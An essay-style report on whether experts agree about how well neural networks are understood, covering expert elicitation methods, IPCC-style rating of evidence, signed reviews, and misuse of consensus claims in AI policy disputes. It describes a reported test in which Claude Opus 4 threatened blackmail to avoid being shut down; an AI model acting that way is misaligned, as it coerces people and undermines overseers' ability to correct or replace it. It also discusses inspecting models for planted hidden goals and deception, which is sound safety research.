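Most published elicitations about AI concern its risks, but they contain useful lessons for questions about interpretability. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that a criminal group with help from a language model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The organisers showed the experts the hardest task the model could solve from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, instead of describing the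 model as "advanced" or "capable". They then repeated the question with harder and harder tasks. The estimates formed a curve linking a model's test results to a probability of harm.

Organisers could use the same idea to link statements D and F. They could ask the panel how many planted goals inspectors would miss if the best account of a model were as good as a model trained with 1%, 10% and 50% of the computing power in turn. Experts who disagree about how far the field has come might still agree about what each level would make possible.

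*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses the IDEA protocol. The experts see the whole risk model before they begin and write a rationale for every first estimate. The organisers then focus the discussion on the estimates with the most disagreement. Doing the same in interpretability would save a lot of time, because most panellists would presumably agree about small models.

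Some researchers have replaced the expert panel with language models, which are cheaper and always available. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes several such attempts, including one where the models' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias. Simulated panellists might produce decent forecasts, but they cannot measure what experts believe. A model trained on thousands of abstracts that call neural networks black boxes may just repeat that description.

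### An elicitation for interpretability

The 33 classical-model studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed had between 4 and 21 experts each. For neural networks, a panel of 16 would have room for people who share Cammarata's view of neurons, people who share Hilton's, learning theorists, and staff who have worked on the internals of an unreleased model. The panel should meet in person if possible. Colson and Cooke mention that experts on World Health Organization panels, who took part remotely, did worse than those in the other studies, though distance may not have been the reason.

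Seeds need numerical answers, so the organisers would have to turn yes-or-no questions into counts. They could use questions like these:

- An outside group is repeating the interventions behind 20 published circuits. In how many cases will the effect be at least half as large as the original paper reported?
- Twelve teams each receive a model with a planted objective. How many will identify it within three days?
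- What score will a named method for describing features get on a benchmark that its makers have not yet released?
- What percentage of its neurons must a named new model keep on each token if its loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%?

The last question repeats inneratom-ai's test on a model the group did not include. This makes it a good seed question, because someone who has read the earlier results has an advantage but can't look up the answer.

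Most of the 33 studies used ten seeds. This panel should have at least 20, because Cooke and colleagues found that real differences between experts show up more clearly with more seeds. The seeds should also cover different methods and families of models, because ten questions about Gemma might amount to one question about whether Gemma is unusual. An expert whose laboratory is running one of the experiments should skip that seed, and the organisers would then have to compare experts on the seeds they have in common.

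Like the survey, the target questions would name one model and one date:

| Statement | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|
| C | Out of 100 behaviours drawn at random from a published list, the number for which a team with full access could find a mechanism and confirm it by intervention within three months |
| D | The computing power needed to train a model as good as researchers' best account of the named model, as a percentage of the computing power behind the named model |
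| E | In 1,000 new situations, the percentage of correct forecasts by people who inspected the internals, minus the percentage by people who saw only outputs |
| F | Out of 50 versions of the model with different planted goals, the number that inspectors would pass as safe, if they may wrongly reject at most five of 50 clean versions |

Answers to D could range from less than 0.01% to more than 50%, so the organisers should score precision on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, a range from 0.001% to 0.1% would look very precise, even though the top of the range is 100 times the bottom.

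The quantity for F is only a proxy for the statement itself. Even if inspectors caught all 50 planted goals, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, far too high to establish F.

The organisers should publish every expert's curve for every target, with names removed, next to the equal-weight and performance-weighted combinations. They could measure agreement by counting how many pairs of experts have overlapping 90% ranges before and after the discussion. If the number rises sharply, much of the original disagreement was probably about what the question meant, though some experts may have given in to the group. The experts' written reasons should help to distinguish these explanations. Even close agreement would be weaker evidence that the experts are right than it seems if their errors are correlated.

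### Whether skill on seeds carries over

The most serious objection to using performance weights here is that someone may be good at predicting the result of next month's replication but bad at judging how much of a frontier model anyone can explain. One difference that might matter a great deal is that the target questions lack answers mostly because nobody could do the experiments needed to answer them, whereas somebody could for the seed questions.

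The published record can't settle this. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later learned the answers to the target questions in only two of the 45 classical-model studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 later ones. Almost all the successes of performance weighting have been in predicting the answers to other seed questions. In the forecasting tournament, Hanea and colleagues grouped each year's best forecasters together the next year without telling them that the group was special. These groups did better than the others every time, but not by a statistically significant margin, and the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones.

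The organisers could test whether experts' skill on easier seed questions carries over to harder ones. They would calculate the weights using only seed questions about small models, then check whether those weights outperform equal weights on seed questions about the largest models that outsiders can study. Going from large open models to frontier models is a different step, but if the weights fail this test, there is no reason to trust them for frontier models.

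They could also commit to running one of the target experiments, chosen by lottery after the panel has finished, so that no expert would know in advance which answer would be checked. C and E are affordable enough to include, and a partial version of D might be. A few such panels would provide a record of how well performance on seeds predicts performance on targets, which the 33 studies lack.

Experts also have to accept the seed questions. Colson and Cooke point out that people who think the seeds are irrelevant will reject the weights, and a prominent researcher given a weight of zero would have a strong motive to think that. In the ice-sheet study, agreeing on the seeds took longer than producing them. An interpretability panel should approve its own list of seeds before anyone answers a question.

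For the target question on F, seed questions about planted goals are at least a fair test of how well an expert judges inspectors' ability to find planted goals. No seed question can test how well an expert judges the chance of missing a goal that nobody planted. If the organisers ask about that chance at all, they should not weight or combine the answers.

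## Panel assessments and jointly signed papers

A structured elicitation can show each expert's estimate, while an assessment panel produces a single text that all its members can accept. Politicians often quote that text as the scientific view. Two international panels have written about interpretability, and two large groups of specialists have signed reviews of their own field. How much agreement these documents show depends on how the authors chose the wording.

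### How a panel arrives at a sentence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the most elaborate procedure. Member governments first agree on an outline, as they did in Hangzhou in February 2025 for the three main volumes of the next assessment, according to the IPCC. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected officers choose among them, seeking a balance of disciplines and regions. The authors review published research and write draft chapters. Outside experts comment on one draft, and experts and governments comment on the next. Finally, government delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. Delegates can soften a sentence or have it removed, but the authors can refuse wording that the chapters don't support.

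The International AI Safety Report, which began with a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, follows a lighter procedure. More than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Subject specialists commented on early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a combined draft. The writers decided which comments to accept, and governments had no veto.

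The UN General Assembly created a third body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, whose 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the panel must report every year and can publish thematic briefs in between with less scientific scrutiny, whereas the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment. A faster panel has less time to check each sentence, but the IPCC's pace would be too slow for neural networks. A panel that finished a seven-year assessment in 2026 would have started in 2019, before *Zoom In* appeared.

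### The IPCC's scales

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) told authors to rate evidence and agreement separately for each finding. They rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high, which gives nine possible combinations.

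The authors then use the two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula, and two findings with the same ratings can get different levels of confidence, but confidence should generally rise with both evidence and agreement. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report those ratings without a confidence level. If the evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as fact.

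The IPCC rates confidence separately from probability. On its probability scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. These fixed meanings prevent the confusion over "likely" that Morgan found among US government science advisers. Under the guidance, authors also may not write "about as likely as not", which means 33 to 66%, when they mean that they don't know. The IPCC was still using both scales in 2022, when *Uncertainty*, a book chapter about them, came out.

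Rating agreement and evidence separately is useful because experts can agree more than the evidence justifies. If Cammarata is right about superposition, researchers' agreement about it in 2024 was an example. Experts can also have plenty of evidence and disagree about what it means. A survey result of "70% agree" doesn't distinguish these situations.

The authors must also publish a *traceable account* of how they weighed the evidence behind each finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that authors can stay too close to an earlier edition. They suggest that all members write down their own judgements before any discussion, as Delphi and IDEA panels do.

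### Six statements on the grid

A panel on neural networks would first have to decide whether to rate each of the six statements or its denial. On the published evidence, it might reasonably arrive at these ratings:

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | What the panel would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true: developers know the architecture and training procedure | Robust | High | A fact, without qualification |
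| B is true: most units or features have accurate descriptions | Limited | Low | The two ratings only |
| C is true: some behaviours have a confirmed mechanism | Medium | High | High confidence |
| D is false: researchers can't account for most of the computation | Medium | High | High confidence |
| E is true: internals predict behaviour in untested situations | Limited | Low | The two ratings only |
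| F is false: inspection can't establish that a model has no dangerous hidden goal | Limited | High | At least medium confidence |

A panel isn't needed for A. The evidence for B is recent and comes mostly from open models smaller than the frontier ones, and researchers still count a neuron's functions in different ways. Rating agreement as "low" may be too harsh, since none of the critics quoted in October denied that most neurons are readable. The rating would rise if a panel asked those critics about B and they accepted it.

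C requires only some successes, and several groups have reported them. The evidence is medium rather than robust because many of the clearest cases are in small networks and Che and Li's objection applies to experiments that push a feature far beyond its normal range. For D, the best published accounts, such as those from Anthropic's autoencoders, fall well short. The decisive test would be to replace a whole frontier model with researchers' account of it, but nobody has published one. E calls for comparing forecasts from a model's internals with forecasts from its outputs alone, and very few studies have done this.

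The grid doesn't suit F well. Hardly anyone has tried to certify that a frontier model lacks a hidden goal, so the evidence is limited, which would normally lower confidence. But the finding is that nobody has a working method, and if that is true, successful demonstrations should be scarce. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because a shortage of studies about an ice sheet isn't evidence about the ice. A panel could therefore justify high confidence that F is false, provided that it explained this reasoning in the traceable account.

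The agreement column is the weakest part of the table. Nobody has measured agreement on these statements, so a panel would have to infer it from papers and conversations.

### What the assessments say about interpretability

Bengio and colleagues write in their executive summary that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". In their chapter on the challenges of managing risk, they write that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that interpretability methods depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. They also say that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. These statements fit the ratings for D and F.

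They are more hopeful about the future in their chapter on safeguards. Researchers had shown in a proof of concept that tools for analysing a language model's computation could help evaluators find harmful behaviours. In 2025 Anthropic began to examine its models' internals for signs of what it calls situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. But few developers used such methods, and nobody had shown that they were competitive with other evaluation methods. They end the discussion by noting "significant debate among experts over the promise of interpretability and formal verification".

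Readers can learn very little about the debate from that sentence. "Significant" could describe an even split or a vocal minority of one in ten. The sentence also groups interpretability with formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a model meets a safety condition, though an expert could easily think one promising and the other hopeless. The IPCC would have required its authors to attach ratings to such a statement.

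Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the assessment's draft, and the published version has the heading "Model outputs cannot yet be reliably explained". A company with a reliable method for explaining outputs would have had some motive to object. The heading's publication is only weak evidence that no such method existed, because a company might prefer to keep one secret and the writers could overrule its comments. The assessment covers only research published before December 2025, so it excludes the work on neurons that followed Cammarata's essay.

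The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) briefly discusses interpretability in a list of responses to the difficulty of testing AI. The panel's members write that interpretability methods are becoming more important in the search for hidden dangerous behaviours. Their first example is *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They call this promising but say the reasoning must be faithful and legible to people. Their second example is a classifier that uses a model's activations to answer questions such as whether the model is being honest. Outsiders could check such a classifier on a closed model only if the model's developer gave them deeper access.

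Neither example is a mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria. The passage is relevant to E and F, since both methods might help find bad behaviour, but it doesn't address B, C or D. It also doesn't discuss how well neural networks are understood, so it isn't evidence of the UN scientists' opinion on that question.

The General Assembly asked the panel to document disagreements as well as consensus. The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and say nobody has to endorse every point. They mention no disagreement in the passage on interpretability. All 40 may have agreed with it, or most may work on other subjects and have left it to the few who knew the research. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, which would be a good opportunity to rate evidence and agreement separately.

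The two editions of the Singapore Consensus record agreement mainly on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists, as a current frontier of mechanistic interpretability, developing techniques that beat "black-box baselines", which are methods that don't look inside the model. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the main goal is to learn "if and how" the new techniques offer practical advantages over existing ones. The 2026 edition also notes that mechanistic techniques have supplemented the alignment evaluations of some frontier systems. Practical use had therefore grown, but it was still unclear whether the techniques were better than the alternatives. One example, about finding a model's representations of deception or malice, appears word for word in both editions. It may still be true, but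 reusing text in this way can anchor a panel to what it wrote before.

These assessments involve some of the same people, so it would be a mistake to add them together as if they were independent. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel.

### Two reviews by specialists

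Panels of this kind have to cover topics ranging from labour markets to biological weapons. Reviews by interpretability researchers differ as evidence because these researchers know the subject far better and also have more to gain from the field's reputation.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper with 29 authors published in January 2025, covered the field's methods, applications and use in policy. Sharkey and colleagues listed goals such as monitoring models for dangerous reasoning, changing their behaviour, extracting knowledge from them, and predicting their behaviour in new situations. They concluded that the field had "considerable distance to cover" before making satisfactory progress towards most of these goals. The prediction goal is close to statement E, so they regarded E as not yet achieved.

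In November 2026, Barez and 26 coauthors asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They wrote that people don't yet understand how neural networks work, and that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also listed false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

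The two reviews have 54 different authors between them, and only Stella Biderman and Mor Geva signed both. The reviews reached similar verdicts 22 months apart. Together they are better evidence of agreement among specialists than either review alone, although Bengio is a senior adviser to the later one.

The later review also shows how the field is divided, with Barez and colleagues describing six research orientations. *Pragmatic* researchers work on specific safety tasks and measure success on stand-ins for the real problem. *Ambitious* researchers want a complete mechanistic account of a model. Others study how models learn, trace the causes of a behaviour back through time, train models to interpret themselves, or automate the research.

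The split between pragmatic and ambitious aims became public in 2025, when Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving away from full reverse engineering. Earlier that year, the team had reported that simple classifiers detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, a discouraging result for anyone who hoped a more faithful decomposition of the model would also be more useful. The team now prefers to start with a concrete problem and try the simplest method first.

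Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim that December in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that knowing the mechanism helps most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be either honest or scheming. He also thought that real understanding is more likely to carry over to new models. Both points are more about F than about today's products. A pragmatist could reply that a method which can't yet beat a simple classifier on an easy task is unlikely to work on a hard one.

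Nanda and Gao could still give identical answers about all six statements. They disagree about whether D will become true soon enough to matter, and whether researchers need D to achieve E or F.

### What a signature shows

The signatures of 29 leading specialists don't show that the field agrees with a verdict, or even that each of the 29 agrees with every sentence. Sharkey and colleagues explain that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined the authors' perspectives on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and that the result need not reflect any individual author's views. Bengio and colleagues attach a similar disclaimer to their assessment, which need not reflect even the chair's views.

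Author selection is a larger problem. Suppose a field of 300 researchers is evenly divided over whether mechanistic interpretability is a promising route to safe AI. The organisers of a review invite 60 people they know, 45 of whom think it is promising. Twenty-seven of the 45 accept, but only two of the 15 sceptics do, since few people want to spend months reviewing work they consider a dead end. The paper then has 29 authors, 93% of whom hold an opinion that half the field rejects. This can happen without anyone behaving badly, and readers can't detect it from the names alone.

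Some critics, such as Guest and colleagues, reject the premise that neural networks are mysterious, so they are unlikely to sign a paper about how to solve the mystery.

Authors also negotiate the wording until everyone can accept it. Someone who thinks the field is 5% of the way to its goals could sign "considerable distance to cover", and so could someone who thinks it is 60% of the way there. Nanda, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Tom McGrath of Goodfire all signed. Within two years, Nanda's and Lindsey's teams had turned towards nearer-term safety work, while McGrath's colleague Cammarata was arguing that most neurons were already readable. The sentence they signed was compatible with all of these positions.

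A joint paper is stronger evidence when known opponents write it together, or when the authors would have preferred a different conclusion. The statement that "much remains to be done" is therefore weak evidence when it comes from the researchers who would do the work. Barez and colleagues' doubt about whether mechanistic methods are suitable for safety is stronger evidence. Organisers could make such papers much more informative by publishing the names of people who declined to sign and letting authors mark the sentences they disagree with.

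### Do panels lean towards caution?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They thought the norms of science, such as restraint and scepticism, make researchers more afraid of raising a false alarm than of missing a real one. One of their cases was the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in ice flow because its authors thought they knew too little about it. The next assessment projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres.

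One reply is that a list of underestimates doesn't prove a bias unless someone has also counted the overestimates. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that there were some. In 1990, for instance, the IPCC projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued to grow, but the world has since warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the IPCC had assumed. Authors can also reasonably leave a poorly understood process out of a range if they say so, but the range can mislead readers when people quote it without that warning. In its guidance, the IPCC tries to limit this problem by encouraging authors to describe unlikely outcomes that would have severe effects.

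In interpretability, it isn't obvious which answer is the cautious one. Scientists wary of claiming success will say that networks are poorly understood, while officials who don't want to alarm the public may avoid saying that nobody can rule out a dangerous goal. A panel with both could understate C and play down the fact that F is false.

Accepting F too early would do more harm than accepting C too late. A panel that is slow to accept C gives readers an outdated picture of the research, but if it accepts F too early, someone may deploy a dangerous model because an inspector passed it. A panel should therefore demand more evidence for F than for C, and say openly that it is doing so.

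### What a panel can establish that a survey cannot

Panel members have time to read, so a careful panel would catch mistakes like the one inneratom-ai found in Goodfire's count of neurons. Few people would check for such mistakes while filling in a questionnaire. A panel can also agree on a definition of "most of the computation" and explain why it trusts one experiment more than another, and outsiders can then examine its reasons.

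But a panel can't show what share of the field agrees. The UN panel's "broad consensus" is among 40 people who weren't chosen as a sample of interpretability researchers. A survey can estimate that share, though its accuracy depends on how many people reply. It can also reach people no organiser would invite, and it lets a company's employees disagree with their employer in private.

The two methods would work well together on the IPCC's grid, with a panel rating the evidence and a survey measuring agreement. If the panel rated the evidence for B as limited but 85% of interpretability researchers said B was true, then either many researchers believed B without enough evidence, or many had seen unpublished results. Separate figures for people who have worked on unreleased models would help show which explanation was right.

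## Use and misuse of consensus claims in policy disputes

Politicians seldom read panel reports or survey tables. They usually hear what experts think from people who want a law passed or blocked. For neural networks, nobody had surveyed researchers on statements B to F, so people on both sides asserted what was known without a survey figure to cite.

### The problem that was "resolved"

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order telling companies developing the most capable AI models to give the government safety test results and information about the models' training. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024) reports that an open letter of protest followed on 3 November. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent the letter, and the Press Herald named Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify among the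 signatories. Yann LeCun, who then ran Meta's AI research, also signed, as did the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

The signatories were mainly worried about start-ups and open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change, but the firm also made a scientific claim. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes it as telling the President, and later the UK Parliament, that advocates of safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI, but recent advancements "have resolved this issue, thereby ensuring the integrity of open-source code models".

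Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim to the US Senate on 6 December, at one of a series of forums on AI. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) put it more simply, writing that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", but he didn't name any of the advances.

Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, repeats whole passages of Casado's statement with "U.K." in place of "America". A legislator who saw the claim in both Washington and London might have thought that two independent sources agreed.

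Casado's argument depends on his claim that the black box problem was solved, although the sentence reads like an aside. He argued that open-source AI is safe without heavy regulation because thousands or millions of people can read open code and spot its flaws. This works for ordinary software, which programmers can read, but a downloaded model is mostly weights, and people inspecting those won't find many flaws unless researchers can explain them.

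Researchers had not solved the problem of understanding neural networks by autumn 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper and the most celebrated result of that autumn, reported readable features in a model with only one layer. In a survey that Grace and colleagues sent out in October 2023, most respondents doubted that AI systems would explain their choices correctly even by 2028. The question was about users rather than researchers, but respondents are unlikely to have answered that way if they thought the problem was already solved.

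### The admissions, and the missing correction

Yudkowsky and Soares quote Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as responding, "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false." He added that no reasonable misreading of the research could explain the statement.

Nanda's reply is also a claim about what experts think, and he hadn't surveyed anyone either. It is more believable than the firm's claim because, if the problem had been solved, somebody could have refuted him by producing the method. Nanda's team would have been among the first to want it.

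Casado later admitted, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" what he signed, and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". People can sign an open letter without agreeing with every sentence in it. Carmack signed because he opposed the executive order, and the letter also included a sentence about interpretability. LeCun may have done the same. He is a far better-known scientist than Nanda, so someone counting eminent names could have concluded that experts agreed with the firm.

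An admission on social media or to a reporter doesn't reach the people who received the original claim. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory had contacted either government to correct the claim. They campaign for the opposite policy, so other sources are worth checking. UK Parliament's *Large language models* page lists letters between the committee and the government from after the Lords' report, but no correction from the firm. The copy of Casado's statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website has no correction either. Someone may have written privately, but nobody appears to have corrected the public record.

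The Lords don't seem to have believed the claim. In *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that the process by which a model reaches an answer is typically called a "black box", because it is not always possible to trace how a given input produces a given output. The committee cited the charity Sense about Science for this. It listed the difficulty of interpreting black-box processes among the reasons for doubt about using language models in high-stakes settings. It also warned that if a model running part of the power or water supply suddenly failed, its opacity could make the fault extremely hard to fix.

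The Lords did cite the firm's evidence, but on other subjects: competition with countries that don't share British values, market concentration, and the danger that large companies would use speculative fears to win a "government-protected cartel". These were the firm's better arguments, and none of them depends on whether anyone understands neural networks. The false sentence didn't help the firm with the Lords, and the firm lost some credibility with researchers because of it.

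### Whether researchers' publicity prepared the claim

The venture capitalists' claim in the letter to Biden had some basis in what interpretability researchers had said. When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, a month before the letter, it said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". A specialist would take this to mean that a method had worked on a toy model and might work on bigger ones, given a lot of effort and money, but an investor might well think the scientific problem had been solved.

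Before Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in May 2024, MIT researcher Stephen Casper wrote down ten predictions about what the company's next paper on sparse autoencoders would and wouldn't do. He admired the experiments but thought the paper fell short of his expectations, mainly because it didn't show the method beating simpler ones at a practical task. He had begun to worry that "safety washing", or research that makes a company look careful without making its products safer, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

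The researchers did state the limits of their work. They said they had chosen their examples because they were easy to interpret. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the work had only begun, that the team had found a small subset of the model's concepts, and that finding them all with the same technique would take far more computing power than training the model had.

This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty but a weaker one to Casper's worry about the impression that publicity leaves, because many more people talked to the version of Claude that described itself as a bridge than read a section on limitations. Still, the 2024 paper can't have caused a claim that Andreessen Horowitz made in 2023. The 2023 announcement could have contributed, but the firm never said which advances it meant, so nobody can trace the claim to any particular research.

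### "Nobody understands AI"

The opposite overstatement gets less criticism, perhaps because it sounds modest. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in their own title with the single word "No". They present as the conventional view a 2024 remark by Leo Gao of OpenAI, that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work", and add similar admissions by the heads of three leading AI companies. If "understand" means anything like D or F, they are probably right about what most specialists think. But one researcher and three chief executives are not a measurement, and a reader who stopped at "No" would never guess that C is true. (Yudkowsky and Soares do go on to describe one such success, the Transluce demonstration, with admiration.)

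An expert's opinion is easy to quote selectively, and campaigners on either side of a dispute could do this with Nanda's. He told Andreessen Horowitz that the problem was not solved, and in an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* he said that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He then immediately began to describe what the field had achieved. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he expects current methods to fall short of a highly reliable check on superintelligent systems, partly because it is so hard to prove that deception is absent, but he still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. Potts, who has seen several unfashionable areas of AI become central, including reinforcement learning in 2022, recommends going "claim by claim" instead of dismissing a whole field.

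Some critics think that the talk of mystery does harm. In Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Part of what goes on in a model, the way training turned data into particular weights, is opaque to everyone.
2. Much else about an AI product is a decision that its makers took, such as which data to use, what hidden instructions to give the model and how to filter its answers.
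3. The makers know these things and could publish them.
4. Calling the whole product a black box makes the second kind of ignorance look like the first.
5. So the phrase helps companies to avoid questions that they could answer.

Salvaggio's example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk had promised would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". According to Salvaggio, a line of plain English in its hidden instructions distinguished it at launch. Anyone who saw that line could tell why Grok behaved differently without using a sparse autoencoder.

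The argument is sound but limited. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans can say what data it used and publish the refusal rates for different groups of applicants, even if nobody can explain a single neuron. Steps 2 and 3 rest on statement A, which is true for the developer's own staff. It is harder to show that companies use the phrase as an excuse. Salvaggio relies more on the commercial motive, that awe helps sales, than on cases of a company refusing to answer a question on these grounds.

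Salvaggio is wrong to play down the opaque part. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where the model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened blackmail in 84% of the runs. Salvaggio says that the model was following statistical patterns triggered by the prompt, which left it little choice, and that "we know how that part works". But the model did something else in the other 16% of runs, and his explanation would have fitted a blackmail rate of 20% just as well. The prompt explains why blackmail came up at all, but we would need something like E to say how often it would happen, or whether it would happen in a real office.

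The phrase "black box" can also change meaning in the middle of a dispute. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote a memo defending the department's blacklisting of Anthropic. According to MINT Research (2026), he warned that the company could "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations, and that the department would have to operate a "black box". His complaint was about who controls the model and what the customer can see, so it would have applied even if Anthropic's researchers understood every neuron. Two of the three actions the memo was meant to justify had already happened by then. In August a judge voided the blacklisting and called the government's justification "slim", though The Next Web reported in October 2026 that an appeals court had upheld a separate designation by two votes to one.

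### What Amodei's essay asks for

The best-known policy argument that cites our poor understanding of neural networks comes from Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, builds them. He writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are right to be alarmed that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the company had found at most 3%.

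He describes a race between interpretability and AI capability. He thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable to deploy such a system in total ignorance of how it works. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models, like a medical scan, within five to ten years. He concludes that more people should work on interpretability, governments should make companies disclose their safety practices, and the United States should restrict exports of AI chips to China. He argues that the export restrictions would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to wait for interpretability to catch up.

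A two-year lead isn't enough by Amodei's own dates. Five to ten years from 2025 is 2030 to 2035, at least three years after the early arrival he fears. He could answer that a partial scan is much better than none, and that Anthropic's goal for 2027 was interpretability that can detect most problems. He also thinks the chip controls are worthwhile for other reasons. But the argument for them from interpretability also assumes that companies with a two-year lead would slow down and use it for safety. His essay gives little reason to expect that, and agreement among interpretability researchers couldn't support the assumption, because it is about how companies and governments would behave.

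Amodei cites how poorly neural networks are understood to argue for rules that would bind his own company, which does not fit the charge that mystery is an excuse. The rules are light, however, and the chip controls he supports would mostly hurt his competitors. He also points out that companies can lose business if their models are opaque. Where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, they cannot legally use a model that nobody can explain.

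### Petitions, percentages and what they do to people

Climate campaigners and their opponents had already tried most of these tactics. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organization, began circulating a petition against the Kyoto Protocol. The petition denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming from greenhouse gases. It came with a letter from a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences and an article formatted to look like one from the Academy's journal. The Academy said publicly that it had nothing to do with the petition and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the article.

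More than 31,000 people signed the petition, but anyone with a bachelor's degree in a broad range of sciences, including medicine and engineering, was eligible. The website Skeptical Science estimated that there had been 10.6 million eligible American graduates since 1971, so about 0.3% of them had signed. The organisers classified 39 of the signatories as climatologists. In 2001 *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign it, three didn't remember it, one had died, and five didn't reply.

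Most of the signatures were probably real, so "manufactured" fairly describes only how the organisers used them. They presented a count without a denominator as evidence that the profession was divided. Casado did something similar on a smaller scale in the Press Herald. He denied that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic represented most of the people who had helped build the industry and called the rest a silent majority, but it is hard to see how he knew the views of people who had not expressed them.

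Advocates of climate action have also overstated consensus findings. The day after Cook and colleagues published their count of climate papers in May 2013, Barack Obama's Twitter account announced that 97% of scientists agreed that climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". The 97% was a share of paper abstracts, counting only those that took a position on the cause of warming. Cook's team hadn't asked whether warming was dangerous, so the figure isn't evidence that scientists think it is, though most climate scientists may well think so.

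Opponents then used the same data to claim a consensus of 0.3%. They divided the few dozen abstracts that explicitly named humans as the main cause of global warming by all 11,944 abstracts, including the thousands that hadn't discussed the cause.

Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested in 2017 whether consensus claims influence people. They asked about 2,000 Americans to estimate what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, then showed them different messages and asked again.

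| What people saw | Average change in their estimate |
|---|---|
| The 97% figure | Up 20 points |
| The Oregon Petition | Down 9 points |
| The 97% figure, then the petition | Almost none |
| The figure, a short warning that some groups try to mislead the public, then the petition | Up 6 points |
| The figure, a detailed account of what was wrong with the petition, then the petition | Up 13 points |

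A misleading petition could cancel the effect of a true consensus figure, but a detailed warning given in advance preserved about two-thirds of that effect.

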